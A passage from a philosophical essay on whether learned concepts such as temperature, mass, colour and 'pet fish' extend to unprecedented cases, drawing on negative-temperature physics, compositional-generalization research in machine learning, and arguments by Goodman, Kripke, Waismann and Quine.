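Frenkel and Warren replied to Dunkel and Hilbert in a paper (preprint 2014, journal publication 2015). According to the review *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* (2021), they showed that Gibbs's entropy violates the basic thermodynamic principle that two bodies in thermal equilibrium with each other should have the same temperature.

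The toy spins show how large the failure can be. If one sample has 75 of its 100 spins excited and another has 150 of its 200, the excited fraction is the same, so on average no energy flows between them. Boltzmann's values of kT for the two samples are nearly equal, at −0.94e and −0.93e, and the gap shrinks as samples get larger. Gibbs's values differ enormously, at 5.2 million e and 3.5 trillion e.

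*In defence of negative temperature* also reports that Gibbs's temperature can even give the wrong direction for heat flow. Suppose 148 of the 200 spins are excited instead of 150. The larger sample still has the higher Gibbs temperature, at about 420 billion e, but it now has the smaller share of excited spins. When the samples touch, energy flows on average from the smaller sample to the larger one, and so from the lower Gibbs temperature to the higher.

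Larger samples don't remove the problem. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) proves that, in the limit of very large systems, the two temperatures coincide wherever Boltzmann's is positive, and the inverse of Gibbs's temperature is zero wherever Boltzmann's is negative. A sample with 60% of its spins excited and one with 90% would then both have an infinite Gibbs temperature, even though energy would flow from one to the other.

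Most of the later work favours Boltzmann's entropy. *The stumbling block of the Gibbs entropy* (2015) calls it the only generally valid one, but adds that negative-temperature states seem to be unstable in the presence of systems whose energy has no upper limit. The 2021 review still describes opposing camps, but it accepts Frenkel and Warren's objection. It also cites work on a phase transition at negative temperature that Gibbs's approach could not characterize.

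A physicist in 1950 who had studied only large systems at positive temperatures would have calculated the same temperature from either entropy. The definitions were like Alice's and Bob's rules for the four-value pairs, which agree on every pair that occurs. But physicists had more to go on than past temperatures, because they also expected temperature to predict whether heat would flow between two bodies. Only Boltzmann's definition still does this when most of the spins are excited.

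So someone could have worked out the better extension before 1951 from known laws and an established purpose for the concept. The laws alone would not have been enough, because they imply both columns of the table. Dunkel and Hilbert put more weight on other properties that physicists expect of temperature, such as being positive. No one has to rank these expectations for ordinary gases, because large samples satisfy all of them.

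### Newton's "mass" and the older "heavier than"

Physicists may also fail to distinguish two quantities because they don't yet know the law that separates them. The philosopher Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example was Newton's word "mass", which could mean either of two quantities in Einstein's theory of relativity. Rest mass is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass, which is momentum divided by velocity, increases with speed:

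relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two differ by 5 parts in a billion. At 0.6 of the speed of light they differ by 25%. Field concluded, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him, that Newtonians used a word that partially referred to both quantities and did not determinately refer to either.

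Deriving Newton's mechanics from Einstein's doesn't show whether Newton meant rest mass or relativistic mass by "mass". Rivadulla (2004) quotes the physicist Lev Landau, who wrote that one can obtain classical mechanics formally by letting the speed of light, c, go to infinity in the relativistic formulas. In that limit, the factor √(1 − v²/c²) that relates the two masses becomes 1, so the masses are equal.

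Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* adds the case of people before Newton who called one object "heavier than" another. They didn't distinguish mass from weight, which is the force of gravity on an object, and on the surface of the Earth the object with more mass almost always has more weight. But a 30-kilogram stone on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10-kilogram stone on Earth and only about half the weight, because gravity on the Moon is about one sixth as strong.

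Field thinks there is no fact about which stone is heavier in the older sense of the word. If one stone had both more mass and more weight, it would definitely be heavier, because it would be heavier in either sense. He distinguishes the lack of a fact from ignorance of one. Physics may imply that no one can ever find out certain details of the inside of a black hole, yet most people think there are facts about those details. With the two stones, someone could know every mass, weight and force and still have no answer. Defenders of a rival view, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, would say there is an answer that no one can discover, which Field finds "beyond belief".

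Norton gives a reason to expect less indeterminacy. He compares the things a scientific word might refer to with numbers on a line. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we infer that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Whole numbers are far enough apart that the small error doesn't change the answer. Similarly, Norton argues, a word can keep its reference when a theory changes if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. Newton's and Einstein's theories agree almost perfectly about the mass of the Moon, so he thinks "mass" refers to the same property in both, roughly a body's resistance to acceleration.

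This works for slow bodies like the Moon, but at high speed a body's resistance to acceleration isn't a single number. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the force needed for a given acceleration is 1.25 times what rest mass alone would imply if the force is sideways to the motion, and 1.95 times if it is along the motion. Norton also says no quantity close to temperature could serve equally well as temperature. Gibbs's version comes very close for ordinary systems, but it works much less well when most spins are excited.

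Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes that we consider only the range where a theory is accurate when judging whether its terms refer. Near the Earth, for instance, "gravity" can refer to a relation between distant massive bodies, even though general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. By the same principle, "mass" could refer at the speeds where Newton's theory is accurate. But the principle preserves the old concept by limiting where it applies, so it gives no rule for a body at 0.6 of the speed of light, which is outside that range.

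Physicists have mostly dealt with the ambiguity in "mass" by changing how they use the word. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown 2007) reports that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for about fifteen years and that "mass" increasingly meant rest mass. Brown attributes the change to arguments in journals and to standard practice in particle physics. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov still insists that relativity contains two masses, and cites textbook definitions of mass as resistance to acceleration. The two sides make the same predictions about how bodies move. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) considers imprecise definitions usually harmless, but recommends tightening a definition when it leaves open what the term refers to.

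### A distribution over all possible states

Another way to use physics is to keep the definition of a natural latent but replace the distribution learned from the environment with one that covers every physically possible state. The definition's conditions would then apply to uneven gases, excited spins and every other state that physical law allows.

The laws don't determine such a distribution by themselves. Suppose we know only that a particle's speed is below some maximum. If every speed is equally likely, the probability that the particle is moving at less than half the maximum is 1/2. If every kinetic energy is equally likely, the probability is 1/4, because energy grows with the square of speed. If every velocity in three-dimensional space is equally likely, it is 1/8.

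Classical mechanics favours measuring a set of microstates by its volume in the space of positions and momenta. This volume stays the same as the particles in an isolated system move. But weighting the volume by any function of the total energy also gives a quantity that stays the same, so the laws don't determine how much weight each energy should get. The total volume is also infinite unless someone limits the energy and the size of the container.

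A distribution of this kind gives the unevenly heated gas a positive but extremely small probability. For a monatomic ideal gas with 10²² atoms in each half, having one half at 300 kelvin and the other at 400 is less probable than having both at the same temperature by a factor of about 1 followed by 10²⁰ zeros. Almost any label for this gas would therefore satisfy the approximate conditions, as was true for the rare mismatched pairs.

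A broader distribution can also eliminate the concept it was meant to extend. In the four-value example, giving each of the sixteen pairs a probability of 1/16 makes X1 and X2 independent, so the distinction between low and high disappears.

Everyday concepts are at risk for the same reason. The slides for Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* use trees, pencils and apples to illustrate how words might correspond to clusters of similar things. Trees form a cluster because evolution and growth produce bark, wood, roots and leaves together, so someone who sees the trunk can predict much about the rest. But almost none of the possible arrangements of the same atoms at the same energy contain a tree. Even in those that contain a trunk, the surrounding atoms nearly always form a structureless mixture, so seeing the trunk no longer helps someone predict leaves.

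The concept of temperature extends to states that have never existed better than the concept of "tree" does. If the distribution includes many total energies, almost all the microstates at each energy have nearly the same temperature throughout, so you can infer the temperature of the rest of the gas from any one part. This happens because energy is conserved and spreads out, regardless of the history of life on Earth.

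Restricting the distribution to states that are likely to develop from the early conditions of the universe could recover the concept of a tree, but it would give up much of the coverage that motivated the proposal. A tree-like object that no process of growth would produce has negligible probability under this distribution, so the conditions for a natural latent barely constrain whether it counts as a tree.

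### Is the level of description a choice?

Critics can object to the use of physics even for an ordinary gas. Quantities such as temperature depend on coarse-graining, which means treating many microstates as the same. If people choose how to group microstates, different observers could group them differently and arrive at different abstractions.

Some of these choices make no difference. Positions and momenta vary continuously in classical physics, so counting microstates requires dividing their possible values into small cells. Smaller cells give a larger entropy, but they add the same amount at every energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so the size of the cells doesn't affect it.

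Two people can both count the microstates correctly and still group the divided gas differently, because they track different quantities. Recording only the total energy puts it in the same group as a gas at 350 kelvin throughout, while recording the energy of each half puts it in a different group and requires two temperatures.

A defender can reply that the system's behaviour determines which quantities are worth tracking. Wentworth and Lorell point out that chaos makes distant portions of an equilibrium gas approximately independent once the temperature is known, so most molecular detail is useless for predicting one portion from another. They also describe systems that change randomly, step by step. Over a suitable number of steps, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The unchanged part should then be an approximate natural latent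 between the earlier and later states without anyone having to choose it.

But the answer depends on the number of steps. Suppose the temperature difference between the two halves of the gas starts at 100 kelvin and falls by half every hour. After ten minutes it is still 89 kelvin, so anyone predicting the gas's state needs two temperatures. After ten hours it is only 0.1 kelvin, and the total energy is enough for most purposes. Observers who care about the same period will agree on what to track, so grouping microstates isn't arbitrary. But they may disagree if they care about different periods, and the laws don't determine which period matters.

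A gas already at equilibrium has the same temperature over ten minutes as over ten hours, which helps to explain why people with different interests share a concept of temperature. In Purcell and Pound's crystal, however, the spins reached equilibrium among themselves in a small fraction of a second but took minutes to exchange their energy with the rest of the crystal. During those minutes the spins had a negative temperature while the rest of the crystal remained near room temperature, so "the temperature of the crystal" was as ambiguous as the temperature of the divided gas.

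## Do concepts extend to new combinations of familiar parts?

Separately learned concepts extend to a new combination of familiar parts if each concept depends only on its own part and the parts combine in the same way as they do elsewhere. People who have seen giraffes and purple things would agree on what to call a purple giraffe, although none has ever existed. This doesn't help when different parts of a system give different values for a single concept, such as the temperature of the unevenly heated gas. Observing the combinations that do occur also can't show how the parts would combine in the ones that don't.

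A defender of natural abstractions can argue that most unprecedented cases, like the giraffe, are new combinations of familiar parts. Nearly every street scene is new as a whole, but it consists of cars, people and buildings that we already have concepts for. Machine learning researchers call the ability to handle such cases compositional generalization and have studied when it succeeds.

### A green cube and a two-coloured ball

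Suppose a shop sells red balls, red cubes and green balls in equal numbers, but no green cubes. For each toy, we can observe the colours of two patches of its surface and whether each of two pieces of its outline is curved or straight. Colour is a natural latent over the two patches, since either patch reveals it and the patches have nothing else in common. Likewise, shape is a natural latent over the two pieces of outline.

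Both patches of a green cube would be green, as they are on a third of the toys in the shop, and both pieces of its outline would be straight, as they are on another third. Both concepts therefore apply, even though no toy has ever had this combination. The earlier result that every unrealized combination of familiar parts is mismatched was about one latent over all the observables, but here two latents divide the observables between them.

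A ball with one red patch and one green patch is a mismatched combination for the concept of colour. We can describe it completely by giving the colour of each patch, just as we can give the temperature of each half of the heated gas. But these descriptions don't give us a single colour for the ball or a single temperature for the gas.

Whether a new combination is mismatched can depend on what else the environment contains. If the shop sold only red balls and green cubes, any one of the four observables would reveal the other three, so a single latent would cover all four. A green ball would be mismatched for that latent. Customers could still treat colour and shape as separate concepts, but the shop's stock would not require it.

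The easy answer for the green cube also relies on the assumption that shape has no bearing on colour. A rule that labels green balls "green" and green cubes "red" would fit every toy in the shop.

### The missing corner

Predicting what a new combination will do requires a further assumption about how its parts combine. Suppose that a quantity f depends on a and b, and that at least one of the two was zero in every observation so far. Two formulas then fit the observations equally well:

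| a | b | a + b | a + b + c·ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 + c |

The formulas differ by c at (1,1), and c can be any number. More observations in which a or b is zero can't narrow down c, because the product ab is zero in all of them.

Bleach and ammonia are a real example. Each irritates the lungs a little when used for cleaning. Someone who had only used them separately might expect the two effects to simply add, but mixing them produces toxic chloramine gas, so c is large.

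If f is additive, meaning that it is the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b, the three known values determine the fourth:

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

The prediction still depends on the scale on which effects are added. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two habits and 2% of people with only one. If each habit adds one percentage point to the risk, 3% of people with both will get the disease. If each habit doubles the risk, 4% will. The doubling rule is also additive, but in the logarithm of the risk, so two people who assume additivity can make different predictions.

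### Theorems about recombination

A decoder is a function that turns a description of a scene into an image. It is additive if the image is the sum, pixel by pixel, of a separate image for each object. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that additivity can be enough for a learner that sees only images to extend what it learns to new combinations of familiar parts.

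Their theorem assumes that the true process behind the images is additive and that the learner uses an additive decoder that reproduces the training images perfectly. It also assumes that the training cases form a connected region, that the true process is sufficiently nonlinear, and that some technical conditions hold. Under these assumptions, the learner recovers a separate description of each object, up to a change of labels, and its decoder produces the correct image for every combination of object states that occurred separately in training.

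A learner needs the nonlinearity to identify the parts. If the process were linear, the learner could describe two balls by the sum and difference of their heights instead of by each ball's height. Suppose the heights range from 0 to 1 metre. The sum is 2 metres when both balls are at the top, and the difference is 1 metre when one is at the top and the other at the bottom. Combining these values would put one ball at 1.5 metres, higher than either ball has ever been. What counts as a new combination of familiar parts therefore depends on the choice of parts.

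Lachapelle and colleagues trained networks on images of two balls that moved up and down, withholding every image with both balls in the upper half. Additive and non-additive decoders reproduced the training images equally well, with an error of 0.06. On the withheld images, the error was 0.11 for the additive decoder and 0.18 for the non-additive one. With the additive decoder, the learned descriptions also matched the balls' true heights better on these images, scoring 89.5 out of 100 compared with 73.7.

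Lachapelle and colleagues point out that two decoders can both separate the objects in the training images correctly and still disagree about other images, unless something restricts the form of both decoders. They also assume that every recombination is a reasonable scene. This assumption can fail because two solid balls can't occupy the same spot at once, even if each can occupy it at a different time. An additive decoder also can't represent one ball partly hiding another.

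Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow other ways of combining parts. In their framework, a component function turns the description of each part into an intermediate result, and a composition function C combines these results:

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

For a picture of two overlapping shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw each shape on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. Their theorem covers a model that uses the same C as the true process and matches that process on the training data. The model will also match it on every recombination if the training data satisfy two conditions, along with some technical ones. Compositional support requires every value of each part to occur somewhere in training. Sufficient support requires enough variety to work out each component function. If one shape always hides the same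 corner of another, for example, no amount of data will show what is in that corner.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on pictures of two shapes that varied in position, size, colour and outline. In training, at least one shape always stayed at or near a base configuration, much as a or b was always zero in the table. They scored models by R², the share of the variation in the images that a model accounts for. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means the model does worse than always guessing the average image.

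| Model and training data | R² on training combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Network with the right C | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Right C, some positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The ordinary network could also learn the task when its training data covered all combinations, so it failed because of the missing combinations, not a lack of capacity. In the last row, the errors were concentrated at exactly the positions left out of training. Recombining familiar parts doesn't help with these positions, because they are new parts.

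Even with the theorem, the value at the missing corner depends on the choice of C. In the a-and-b example, two people who use the same composition function have already agreed on c. Without that agreement, they can match all the observations and still differ at (1,1). Small variations in both a and b might not reveal the difference, because an interaction might begin only when both exceed 0.1.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) try to justify such restrictions by explaining what makes concepts separate. They propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For instance, a car can move without changing the buildings around it, but its front half can't move without its back half if it is to remain a car.

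They make this precise with derivatives. If two concepts have at most first-order interaction, changing one can't alter the effect of changing the other, which excludes the term c·ab. If they have at most second-order interaction, the term is allowed, but c must be the same everywhere. A single accurate observation at a = b = 0.1 would reveal c, because f would differ from 0.2 by 0.01c. A weaker assumption about how parts combine therefore requires more varied data.

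Brady and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, such limits on interaction allow a model to separate concepts and recombine them correctly. This result helps a defender of natural abstractions, because the restriction comes from the nature of concepts and not from a particular task. But Brady and colleagues also argue that assumptions about which cases occur can never be enough for recombination, which requires a restriction on the process that generates the data. Someone who has only used bleach and ammonia separately might reasonably consider them separate concepts with simple interactions, and so wrongly predict what happens when they are mixed.

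### Experiments with withheld combinations

Neural networks often learn to recombine parts without anyone building in the right rule, if they are trained on enough different combinations. More examples of the same combinations help much less.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image-recognition networks to name two properties of each picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other property. The researchers then tested the networks on the remaining combinations.

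With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were trained on six of the nine combinations. Their accuracy was close to 100% on these, but their accuracy at recognizing digits fell by about 78% on the other three. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by 3% to 17%. We would expect this pattern if the networks used the easier property as a clue to the harder one, because each colour appeared with only two of the three digits in training.

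They also tried n = 3 and k = 1 with four times as many images, but accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. When k = 1, each colour appears with exactly one shape, as in the shop that sells only red balls and green cubes. A network that infers the colour from the shape makes no mistakes in training, however many images there are.

Training on more of the possible combinations greatly improved accuracy. When training included at least three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% in most of the datasets. The networks' internal representations also became nearly additive. For example, the representation of a red square was close to the sum of one vector for red and one for square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are perfectly additive and a technical condition holds, two combinations per value are enough to determine the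 rest, so with ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would determine the other 80. Large pretrained models had only partly additive representations, and they did well on some properties and poorly on others. The researchers selected the best version of each network by its performance on the test combinations, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reach a more positive conclusion, but they scaled something different. Their tasks combined a few modules from a larger set. In the main experiments, each module was a table of numbers, and each task was a small network whose weights were a weighted sum of the chosen modules. A second network received a description of the task and an input, and had to predict the small network's output. They then tested the second network on withheld combinations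 of modules.

Performance on the withheld tasks improved with the number of different training tasks and the size of the network. With 16 modules in groups of up to three, R² on these tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of describing a task, including giving only examples of it. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The improvement from adding training tasks agrees with Uselis and colleagues' finding about variety, since adding tasks adds combinations.

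Redhardt and colleagues also tested four text-to-image models on requests such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The models succeeded more often on kinds of request whose components the researchers could identify from the models' internal activity. This correlation held for all four models, though an AI model judged each image.

In both sets of training experiments, the researchers withheld combinations that they could still produce. The same software drew the training pictures and the withheld ones, and the same summing rule defined the training tasks and the withheld ones. The networks' successes therefore show that they can discover a rule that holds everywhere, but not that a rule which has held so far will hold for a combination that has never occurred. Redhardt and colleagues used synthetic data because they needed to know the process that generated the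 data to control exactly which combinations appeared in training. They note that the process behind real data is mostly unknown, so which training data would be enough is an open question.

### Separate blocks

Generalization also failed in their experiments when the training tasks had disconnected support, meaning that some modules appeared only with one another. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different underlying processes can then produce identical training data, so no learner could tell them apart.

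The four-value example has the same gap. The values 1 and 2 of X1 occur only with 1 and 2 of X2, and the values 3 and 4 only with 3 and 4. Suppose a lamp's brightness, measured from some reference level, equals X1 + X2 for all eight pairs that occur. Even someone who is certain that the brightness is a sum of one term for each observable can't work out the brightness for (1,3). These two sets of terms fit equally well:

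| | Term for X1 | Term for X2 | Brightness at (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | X1 | X2 | 4 |
| Rule B | X1, plus 10 if X1 is 3 or 4 | X2, minus 10 if X2 is 3 or 4 | −6 |

The extra 10 cancels when both values are from the high block and never appears when both are from the low block, so it affects only pairs with one value from each.

Every exact natural latent that takes more than one value divides the possible pairs into blocks of this kind. Observations of the same two observables therefore can't be connected in the way additivity needs to determine the missing pairs. The green cube doesn't have this problem because colour and shape are latents over different observables, and the shop's three kinds of toy link every colour to every shape. Red occurs with both shapes, and balls occur in both colours.

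### Does success require the same representation?

If every successful learner had to represent combinations the same way, that would support the claim that different minds converge. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a result of this kind for concepts with two values each. The result applies to systems that turn each image into a vector and then identify the concepts with a linear rule.

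Uselis and colleagues require a system to name every combination of concepts correctly after learning to do so from any permitted training set. It must also assign the same probabilities whichever permitted set it learned from. One kind of permitted set consists of a reference combination and, for each concept, one combination that differs from the reference only in that concept. With ten two-valued concepts, that is 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Under a standard training method, any system that meets these requirements must represent each combination as a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles to one another. Uselis and colleagues find part of this structure in several large vision models, and the models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

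This theorem helps the defender only to a limited extent. Like the theorem about agents that adapt to many changes, it assumes success on unfamiliar cases and shows what that success requires. Its demand for equal probabilities assumes a form of convergence, and the 2026 paper treats this demand as an idealization. The theorem is also about recognition, where the system is given an image of the new combination and has to name what is in it. A system that recognizes bleach and ammonia in any picture may still be unable to predict what happens when they mix.

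### The redness of cars and markers

The theory of natural latents has its own result about concepts that apply to several kinds of thing. A marker's redness is plausibly a natural latent over the marker's parts, and a car's redness over the car's parts. Wentworth and Lorell asked what makes these the same redness, which led them to the theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*.

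Suppose that a fraction α of the objects someone sees are cars and the rest are markers. The combined distribution is

P = α × P(cars) + (1 − α) × P(markers)

If a latent is approximately natural over this mixture for every value of α, it is also approximately natural over cars alone and over markers alone, so the same rule for assigning "red" works for both. A reader's comment under the post illustrates the requirement with a weighted average of several stock market models. For the latent "market factors" to remain natural under any weights, every model must include those factors. A model that drew each price at random would break the condition.

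If "whatever the value of α" includes 1 and 0, the conclusion follows immediately, because those mixtures contain only cars or only markers. The post calls this version trivial and offers another, which requires only that the error be small at one value of α and that its rate of change there be zero. For redundancy, the second version holds even without the condition on the rate of change. The mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, so if cars make up 1% of the mixture, the error for cars is at most 100 times the error for the mixture.

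For mediation, however, the earlier example of two switches that match on half of all days is a counterexample. Over all days, a constant latent is natural with no error. If the share of matching days rises to 51%, the error is only about 0.0003 bits, and its rate of change at 50% is zero, so the weaker condition holds. But on matching days alone, the same latent has an error of one bit. Naturalness therefore has to hold across a wide range of proportions, not just under small changes around one mixture.

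Even the sound version covers only new mixtures of known distributions. Someone who has learned redness from cars and markers can use it in a shop where 90% of the objects are markers. But everything in a mixture comes from one of its ingredients, so mixing photographs of giraffes with photographs of plums, in any proportion, never produces a photograph of a purple giraffe.

Another comment suggests that the redness latent could apply to a new kind of object, such as ink, without further calculation. That would work for ordinary red ink, because each patch looks like a patch of something familiar and all the patches match. But the ink on some banknotes changes from copper to green as you tilt the note. Each view shows a familiar colour, but no mixture of ordinary copper and green objects contains one that changes between the two.

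The same comment proposes building the concept "red car" from the redness latent and the car latent. The combination would specify that something is a car and that it is red, but it might not capture everything that red cars have in common. If sports car buyers choose red more often than other buyers do, a car with a red door is more likely to have a low roof, and neither "red" nor "car" contains that fact.

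### Pet fish

Psychologists found a similar problem with ordinary phrases. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. They were criticizing the idea that we can work out how well something fits a combined concept from how well it fits each part.

One such rule, from fuzzy set theory, takes the lower of the two scores. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish, though most people would rate it much higher.

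The typical pet fish depends on which fish people keep, as well as on the concepts "pet" and "fish", so a cleverer formula for combining those two concepts wouldn't solve the problem. If people had always kept their fish in garden ponds instead of indoor tanks, the typical pet fish would be something like a carp. The typical pet would still be a dog or a cat, because few pets are fish, and the typical fish would be about the same as now, because few fish are pets.

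When a combination has never occurred, there are no actual examples to show what is typical of it. No one has ever kept a giant squid as a pet, for instance. We can still say what would count as a pet giant squid, because membership in the combined concept follows from its parts. It would have to be both a giant squid and someone's pet. But we can't say what a typical one would be like without working it out from the biology of squid and the habits of pet owners, and two people who share the concepts "pet" and "giant squid" might reach different conclusions.

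Membership doesn't always follow so simply either. A small elephant is still a large animal, and a toy gun isn't a gun, so a listener has to know how each adjective changes the noun after it. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem requires a known composition function, and they give language as a case where a model would have to learn that function.

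## Is the application of a concept to unprecedented cases simply unconstrained?

Past use, shared purposes and the structure of the world usually limit how a concept can apply to an unprecedented case, though they don't always leave a single answer. Some philosophers go further and hold that a concept's history never settles how it applies to anything new. They can point out that causal structure, physical law and recombination each extended a concept only with a further assumption, and argue that if people are free to choose that assumption, they can choose the answer too.

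### Four different claims

Someone who says that a concept is undefined for some case might mean any of these:

1. The definition gives no value for the case.
2. The data don't favour one value over another.
3. Different learners choose different values.
4. There is no fact about which value is right.

The definition of a natural latent gives no value for the pair (1,3), and no number of matching pairs favours one label for it. Some label could still be right, even if learners also disagree about which one.

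Suppose two foragers have seen only two kinds of mushroom. One smells sweet, has pink gills and is harmless. The other smells sour, has white gills and is poisonous. Smell and gill colour each reveal whether a mushroom is poisonous, so "poisonous" is a natural latent over those two features. The foragers then find a mushroom that smells sweet but has white gills. The definition gives no value for this combination, and their experience fits judging by smell and judging by gills equally well. One forager calls the mushroom harmless and the other poisonous. Still, eating it either would make people ill or wouldn't, so one of them is wrong.

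The foragers' case has a right answer because they use "poisonous" to mean whatever makes people ill, and treat smell and gills only as signs of it. The case of the unevenly heated gas would have one too if people used "the temperature of the gas" to mean something beyond the readings, such as the temperature the gas will eventually reach.

Learners can also agree without any of them being right. If everyone reads instruments from left to right and trusts the first reading, everyone will label (1,3) "low", but someone who read from right to left wouldn't be making a mistake. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires learners to agree, so it could hold even if no answer were right. It could also fail where there is a right answer, as it does for the two foragers.

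### Grue and quus

*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, contains the best-known argument that the same data fit rival continuations. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

Something is grue if it is first examined before the end of this year and is green, or is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined next year will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue. Finding another ten thousand green emeralds before the end of the year would support both equally.

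Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets up the problem by supposing that you have only ever computed with numbers smaller than 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "+" you have always meant a function called quus:

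x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider quotes Kripke as saying that he had given himself only a finite number of examples of the function he meant. Your own examples don't include 68 + 57 = 125, and they all fit quus as well as they fit addition.

So far the argument shows only that the record of your past use fits more than one function. Kripke's sceptic goes further and claims that even complete knowledge of your past would not reveal which function you meant. If you reply that adding means counting two heaps together, the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant something that gives 5 when one of the heaps contains 57 or more things. If you reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic can say that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, so a disposition doesn't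 show which answer is correct. People also have no disposition to add numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime.

If this argument works, it works for every concept in every new case, however ordinary. For example, there would be no fact about whether "hot" applies to a gas that reaches equilibrium tomorrow. The argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt that the concept of temperature covers the unevenly heated gas. Nearly everyone who can add also agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, whatever the facts about meaning.

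Kripke made that agreement central to his response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the book as offering a sceptical argument and a "skeptical solution". In the solution, we may say that someone means addition by "+" if their answers match those of the community. The two cases then differ, because a community already agrees on how to add large numbers but may have no common way to talk about a gas with one hot end. Others reject the premises that lead to the paradox. Reinikainen (2022) argues in *Meaning in time* that the paradox is insoluble only for a certain kind of theory about why words mean what they do, and that it counts against such theories.

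Grue and quus both depend on parts that are new. The record contains no emerald with a date after t and no sum with a number as large as 57. The pair (1,3) differs from both examples because its familiar parts point to different answers.

### Open texture and personal identity

Grue and quus are deliberately strange rules applied to ordinary cases. In a 1945 paper, Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had worked with Wittgenstein, instead considered how the ordinary word "cat" applies to a strange animal. He imagined one that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, and asked whether we should call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

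Waismann called this feature of words "open texture". He meant, as Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we can't foresee them all. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, such as that of "tall building", which a council can make precise by choosing a height in metres. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and notes that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

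The argument is too quick, because words can cover cases that people haven't foreseen. No one has thought of every even number, but "divisible by two" covers them all. "Follow X1" likewise covers all sixteen pairs in the four-value example, including those that no one has considered. Waismann also needs to show that everyday words lack such rules. That is plausible for "cat", but it depends on how people use the word, and the limits of our imagination don't establish it. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces one of Waismann's key examples to Wittgenstein and argues that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Similarly, the fact that the data leave a choice doesn't show that there is no right choice.

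Quine made a similar argument in his 1972 review of *Identity and Individuation*, an essay collection edited by Milton Munitz. Philosophers who write about personal identity often describe imaginary cases and ask what our concept implies about them. For instance, a machine might scan a person and build an exact copy on Mars, with the same memories and plans, while the original stays on Earth. Someone with the same memories normally has the same body too, but the copy has those memories in a different body. Quine doubted that the concept contains an answer, because he doubted that "words have some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with".

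This remark still allows past needs to constrain how a word applies to new cases, because those needs can cover more than the cases in which people have used the word. The foragers' need to avoid illness applies as much to the unfamiliar mushroom as to the familiar ones. "Same person" has served several needs, such as deciding who owns a house and whom to punish for a crime. These needs never conflicted while each person had one body and one set of memories. If the copy and the original both claim the house, the need for a single owner means that they can't both keep all of it, but it doesn't determine which of them should.

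### The islanders and the aircraft

Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) contains an example with no strange rules. In Jackman's adaptation, from *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), all birds on an isolated island fly and nothing else there does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". They believe equally firmly that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things.

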